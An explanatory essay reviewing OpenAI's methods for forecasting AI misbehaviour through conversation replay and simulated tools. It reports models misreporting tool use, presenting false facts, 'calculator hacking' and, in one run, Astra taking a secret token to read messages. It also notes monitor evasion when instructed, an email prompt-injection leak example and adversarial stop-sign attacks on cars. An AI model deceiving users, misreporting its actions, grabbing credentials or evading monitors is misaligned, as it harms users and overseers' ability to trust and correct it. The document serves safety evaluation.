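The team had registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change since the previous model, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The score measures how surprising the live results would be if the forecast were true. If a behaviour appears in $K$ of $N$ live replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the score per reply is

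$-\dfrac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$

A lower score is better. An error on a common behaviour affects the average far more than an equally large percentage error on a rare one, so a few behaviours largely decided the result:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts as true against its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
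| Misreporting what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool use about three times as often, an increase the no-change assumption missed completely. It also forecast that the model would fabricate facts half as often, but fabrication became more common. Without that one behaviour, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than the no-change assumption, so the comparison is weak evidence for either method.

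The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The live rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied that the behaviour had almost disappeared, when it had tripled. A developer who relied on the forecast might have stopped working on a growing problem. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

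OpenAI points out that the simulation beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It did so for only three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most, but this split favours the simulation because it selects the behaviours for which assuming no change turned out to be badly wrong, and nobody can make that selection before release.

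The simulation did better against rates estimated from the hard prompts, with closer forecasts for six of nine behaviours. Those estimates were a weak competitor, because each came from a line fitted through only three earlier models. The result also changed as the team revised its work:

| Version of the comparison | Simulation closer than hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
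| Registered after release, before seeing results | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing results | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The last version corrects an error in the hard-prompt estimates. The team also fixed a mistyped live rate that had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. To its credit, the team made both corrections even though they weaken the case for its own method. The paper says the final comparison shouldn't count as confirmatory.

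### The environment or the users

A forecast can fail because users start bringing different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate the two, the researchers ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the rate when GPT-5.4 continues old GPT-5.2 conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it continues its own, and $r(5.4)$ the live rate. Then

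$\dfrac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \dfrac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \dfrac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$

The left side is the full error of the forecast. The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from the artificial environment. These errors can cancel, so the forecast will be right by luck if old conversations double the rate and the environment halves it.

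The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since changed that software. The same kind of problem made the three institutes' scores differ on one mathematics benchmark, and better engineering can probably reduce it.

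The study gives less reason to be confident that people will use a new model as they used the last one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, so people probably used them in similar ways, but a model with new tools could attract quite different requests. For a typical behaviour, the live rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from that model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

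Before trusting a simulation of a new assistant, a laboratory with access to live rates can check the simulated environment by simulating the assistant already in service and comparing the results with its live rates. If they do not match, it is better to repair the simulation than to scale the new forecast by the ratio of live to simulated rates, because scaling can make a forecast worse. For hateful content, a simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 14.3 cases per 100,000 against a live rate of 17.8. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by that ratio raises it from 25.1 to about 31, which is closer to the live rate of 39.0. For non-violent crime, the same method lowers the forecast from 12.0 to about 8, which is further from the live rate of 11.4.

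### Whether the model noticed

Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that let a model recognise a test. The researchers had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and decide whether each came from an evaluation. The copies classed 5.4% of live conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. Much of the difference came from obvious features of the conventional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

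GPT-5.2's reasoning gave a similar result. Mentions of an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of live conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and up to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 0.12% of live conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, compared with 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. Evaluation awareness therefore probably distorted these forecasts very little.

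Replay was less successful with a newer model working as an agent. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on coding tasks, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but that traffic came from several models other than Astra, so OpenAI gives more weight to a direct test of realism, described below.

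### Agents and simulated tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

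The invented responses were unconvincing at first. A judge model that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
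- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the judge chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real sessions.

The result applies to one judge, which the team had tuned together with the simulator, so a better judge might still find differences. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one. This may happen with a new attack or a new kind of misbehaviour, and the simulator would then have little to guide it in the cases that matter most.

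The method is now part of OpenAI's release process. For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%), a difference too large to be chance if the runs were independent. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra searched for credentials more often than its predecessor, although it misbehaved less overall.

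The evaluation awareness that showed in the model's reasoning probably didn't distort these figures much. Even if it had prevented all serious misbehaviour in 9.6% of runs, Astra's rate in the others would be only 0.069%. The simulated environment and the choice of users are bigger sources of uncertainty. The judge picked Astra's simulated sessions as real 42.6% of the time, somewhat below chance, and OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding work isn't a direct guide to what customers will experience.

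### Forecasts that outsiders can make

An independent laboratory can use public conversations in place of ChatGPT's private ones, which it can't replay. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older OpenAI models and users who got free access in return for agreeing to publication. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new last reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

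The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. For the behaviours that depend on it, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside laboratory could therefore use the method as a rough screen, for example to decide which of 20 behaviours deserves a proper test. The method would be little help with the email assistant, because WildChat consists of conversations with a chatbot that had no mailbox. Williams and colleagues say that public data for agents would need a separate check.

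### New, rare and deliberate failures

A replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. The team's automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was fairly common, so this one success doesn't show how sensitive the search is.

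After GPT-5.4's release, a search of about 700,000 live conversations found no new misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average in the conversations searched, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the search always finds any behaviour that appears at least ten times, but a single past success isn't enough to establish that.

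OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Random samples of ordinary traffic are therefore a poor way to measure attacks, which are usually rare. Suppose one email in 100,000 contains a hidden request for a key, and the assistant complies with 8% of these requests. It would leak a key about once in 1.25 million emails, and a replay of ordinary mail would almost certainly miss the leak.

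The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If conversations of type $s$ make up a share $w_s$ of live traffic and cause failures at a rate $r_s$, the live rate is

$\sum_s w_s r_s$

A laboratory can measure the 8% success rate by running the attack email a few hundred times, while the operator estimates from its logs how common such emails are. Multiplying the two gives the live leak rate without millions of replays. But attackers can send more or fewer of these emails at any time. If someone publishes a working email and attacks become 100 times as common, leaks also become 100 times as common, although the assistant is no more vulnerable than before. Security reports should therefore keep the success rate per attack separate from the expected number of incidents.

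### Stop signs on real cars

Car makers have had a similar problem for longer. Researchers have known for years that stickers on a road sign can make an image-recognition model miss the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that specially printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving. It remained unclear whether such attacks would work on cars in general.

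Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. Each attack uses stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the camera. The makers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers using two openly available models and hoped they would also work on the cars.

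They first rebuilt the attacks and checked them in the laboratory, where two performed almost exactly as published and the third did better. On the cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car failed in all three runs, and the other two succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers moved their attacks from one laboratory model to another.

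| Attack | Published success on other laboratory models | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The laboratory results didn't predict which attack would do best. FTE, the strongest in the laboratory, never worked on the cars, while RP₂, the weakest, worked every time against one car's stop-sign detector. One other attack also succeeded against that detector, but neither could hide a speed limit sign from the same car. Dividing the published rates by eight would have given a badly wrong forecast for every car, because that one detector was more vulnerable to the two attacks than the laboratory models had been, and the other systems resisted every attack.

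Wang and colleagues found a possible reason in how the cars store detected signs. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores a sign after detecting it even briefly. For the same reason, an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

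If the approach consists of $m$ moments, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack succeeds at moment $j$ with probability $f_j$, the success rates for the whole approach are

$\text{hiding} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad \text{false sign} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$

With five moments and an 80% chance at each, a hiding attack succeeds in $0.8^5$, or 33%, of approaches. A false sign with a 20% chance at each moment succeeds in 67%. Earlier studies averaged the success rate over video frames, which would make the hiding attack look four times as strong as the false sign. When the researchers applied their formula to six laboratory models, the average success rate of the three hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result on the cars.

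Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. No attack worked on the one car that didn't store signs in memory, and the car that two attacks worked on did store them. The cars' recognition models probably differ from the laboratory ones in other ways, which outsiders can't examine.

The researchers ran the road test under controlled conditions, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has far more chances to detect the sign. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it for the whole approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% of the time at 30 mph. The attacks might therefore work better on a real road. The researchers also tested each combination only three times, and three failures in a row are compatible with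 a true success rate of up to 63%.

Laboratory tests could overstate or understate the email assistant's risk. If a hidden request has to get past an incoming filter (which it does 50% of the time), the model (40%) and an outgoing filter (40%), the assistant leaks in 8% of runs, but a laboratory that tested only the model would report 40%. If the assistant saves notes for later sessions, however, a hostile instruction needs to get into those notes only once, so testing each email in a fresh mailbox would understate the risk.

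### Whether only live monitoring can settle security

Live use has the real filters, the real tools and the current version, so nobody has to guess how well a simulation matches them. It has also revealed failures that tests missed. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model showed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations hadn't captured. Given such failures and the gaps described above, some people might conclude that only monitoring in live use can show whether a system is secure.

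Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. An operator can repair the assistant after it leaks a key, but can't make the key secret again. Developers can reduce the damage by releasing in stages. OpenAI allowed only limited internal use of the long-running model, and planned to give a group of testers first access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Staged release helps most with accidents, because attackers may wait until the system is widely available or protects something worth stealing.

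A clean record in live use can also be weak evidence that an assistant resists attacks. If an assistant handles a million emails without a leak, but only ten of them contained a hidden request, the record is no better evidence than ten clean runs in the laboratory. The operator may not know there were ten, because a failed attack may leave no obvious trace. Laboratory testers can send 1,000 attack emails in an afternoon and know exactly how many they sent.

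Monitors also make mistakes, and some of the evidence they rely on may be getting weaker. OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all live use of Astra with tools. In the same card, it reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did. When told to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded. The monitor has to be tested before release or alongside live use, because its own records can't show what it missed.

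Live data also make it hard to find causes. If leaks double after an update, the new model may be worse, users may have connected more mailboxes, or attackers may have found a better wording. Replaying the same tasks with both models removes the last two explanations, which is one reason OpenAI still simulates systems it also monitors.

There is therefore a stronger case for using both than for using either alone. Laboratory tests measure how the system responds to attacks that may still be rare, and monitoring shows how often attacks arrive and whether the forecasts were right. OpenAI could tell that it had underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold only because it had recorded a forecast and then measured the live rate the same way.

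An independent laboratory can rarely compare forecasts with live use, because users' conversations are private, for good reasons, and the developer chooses which totals to publish. If the operator's terms allow it, the laboratory can open an ordinary account, plant a key in its own mailbox and attack the live product. This tests the current version and its filters, but not how they handle other people's mail or the attacks those people receive. To check the developer's forecasts, the laboratory would also need a copy of them from before release, the judge's exact prompt, and live counts from someone outside the team that made the forecasts.
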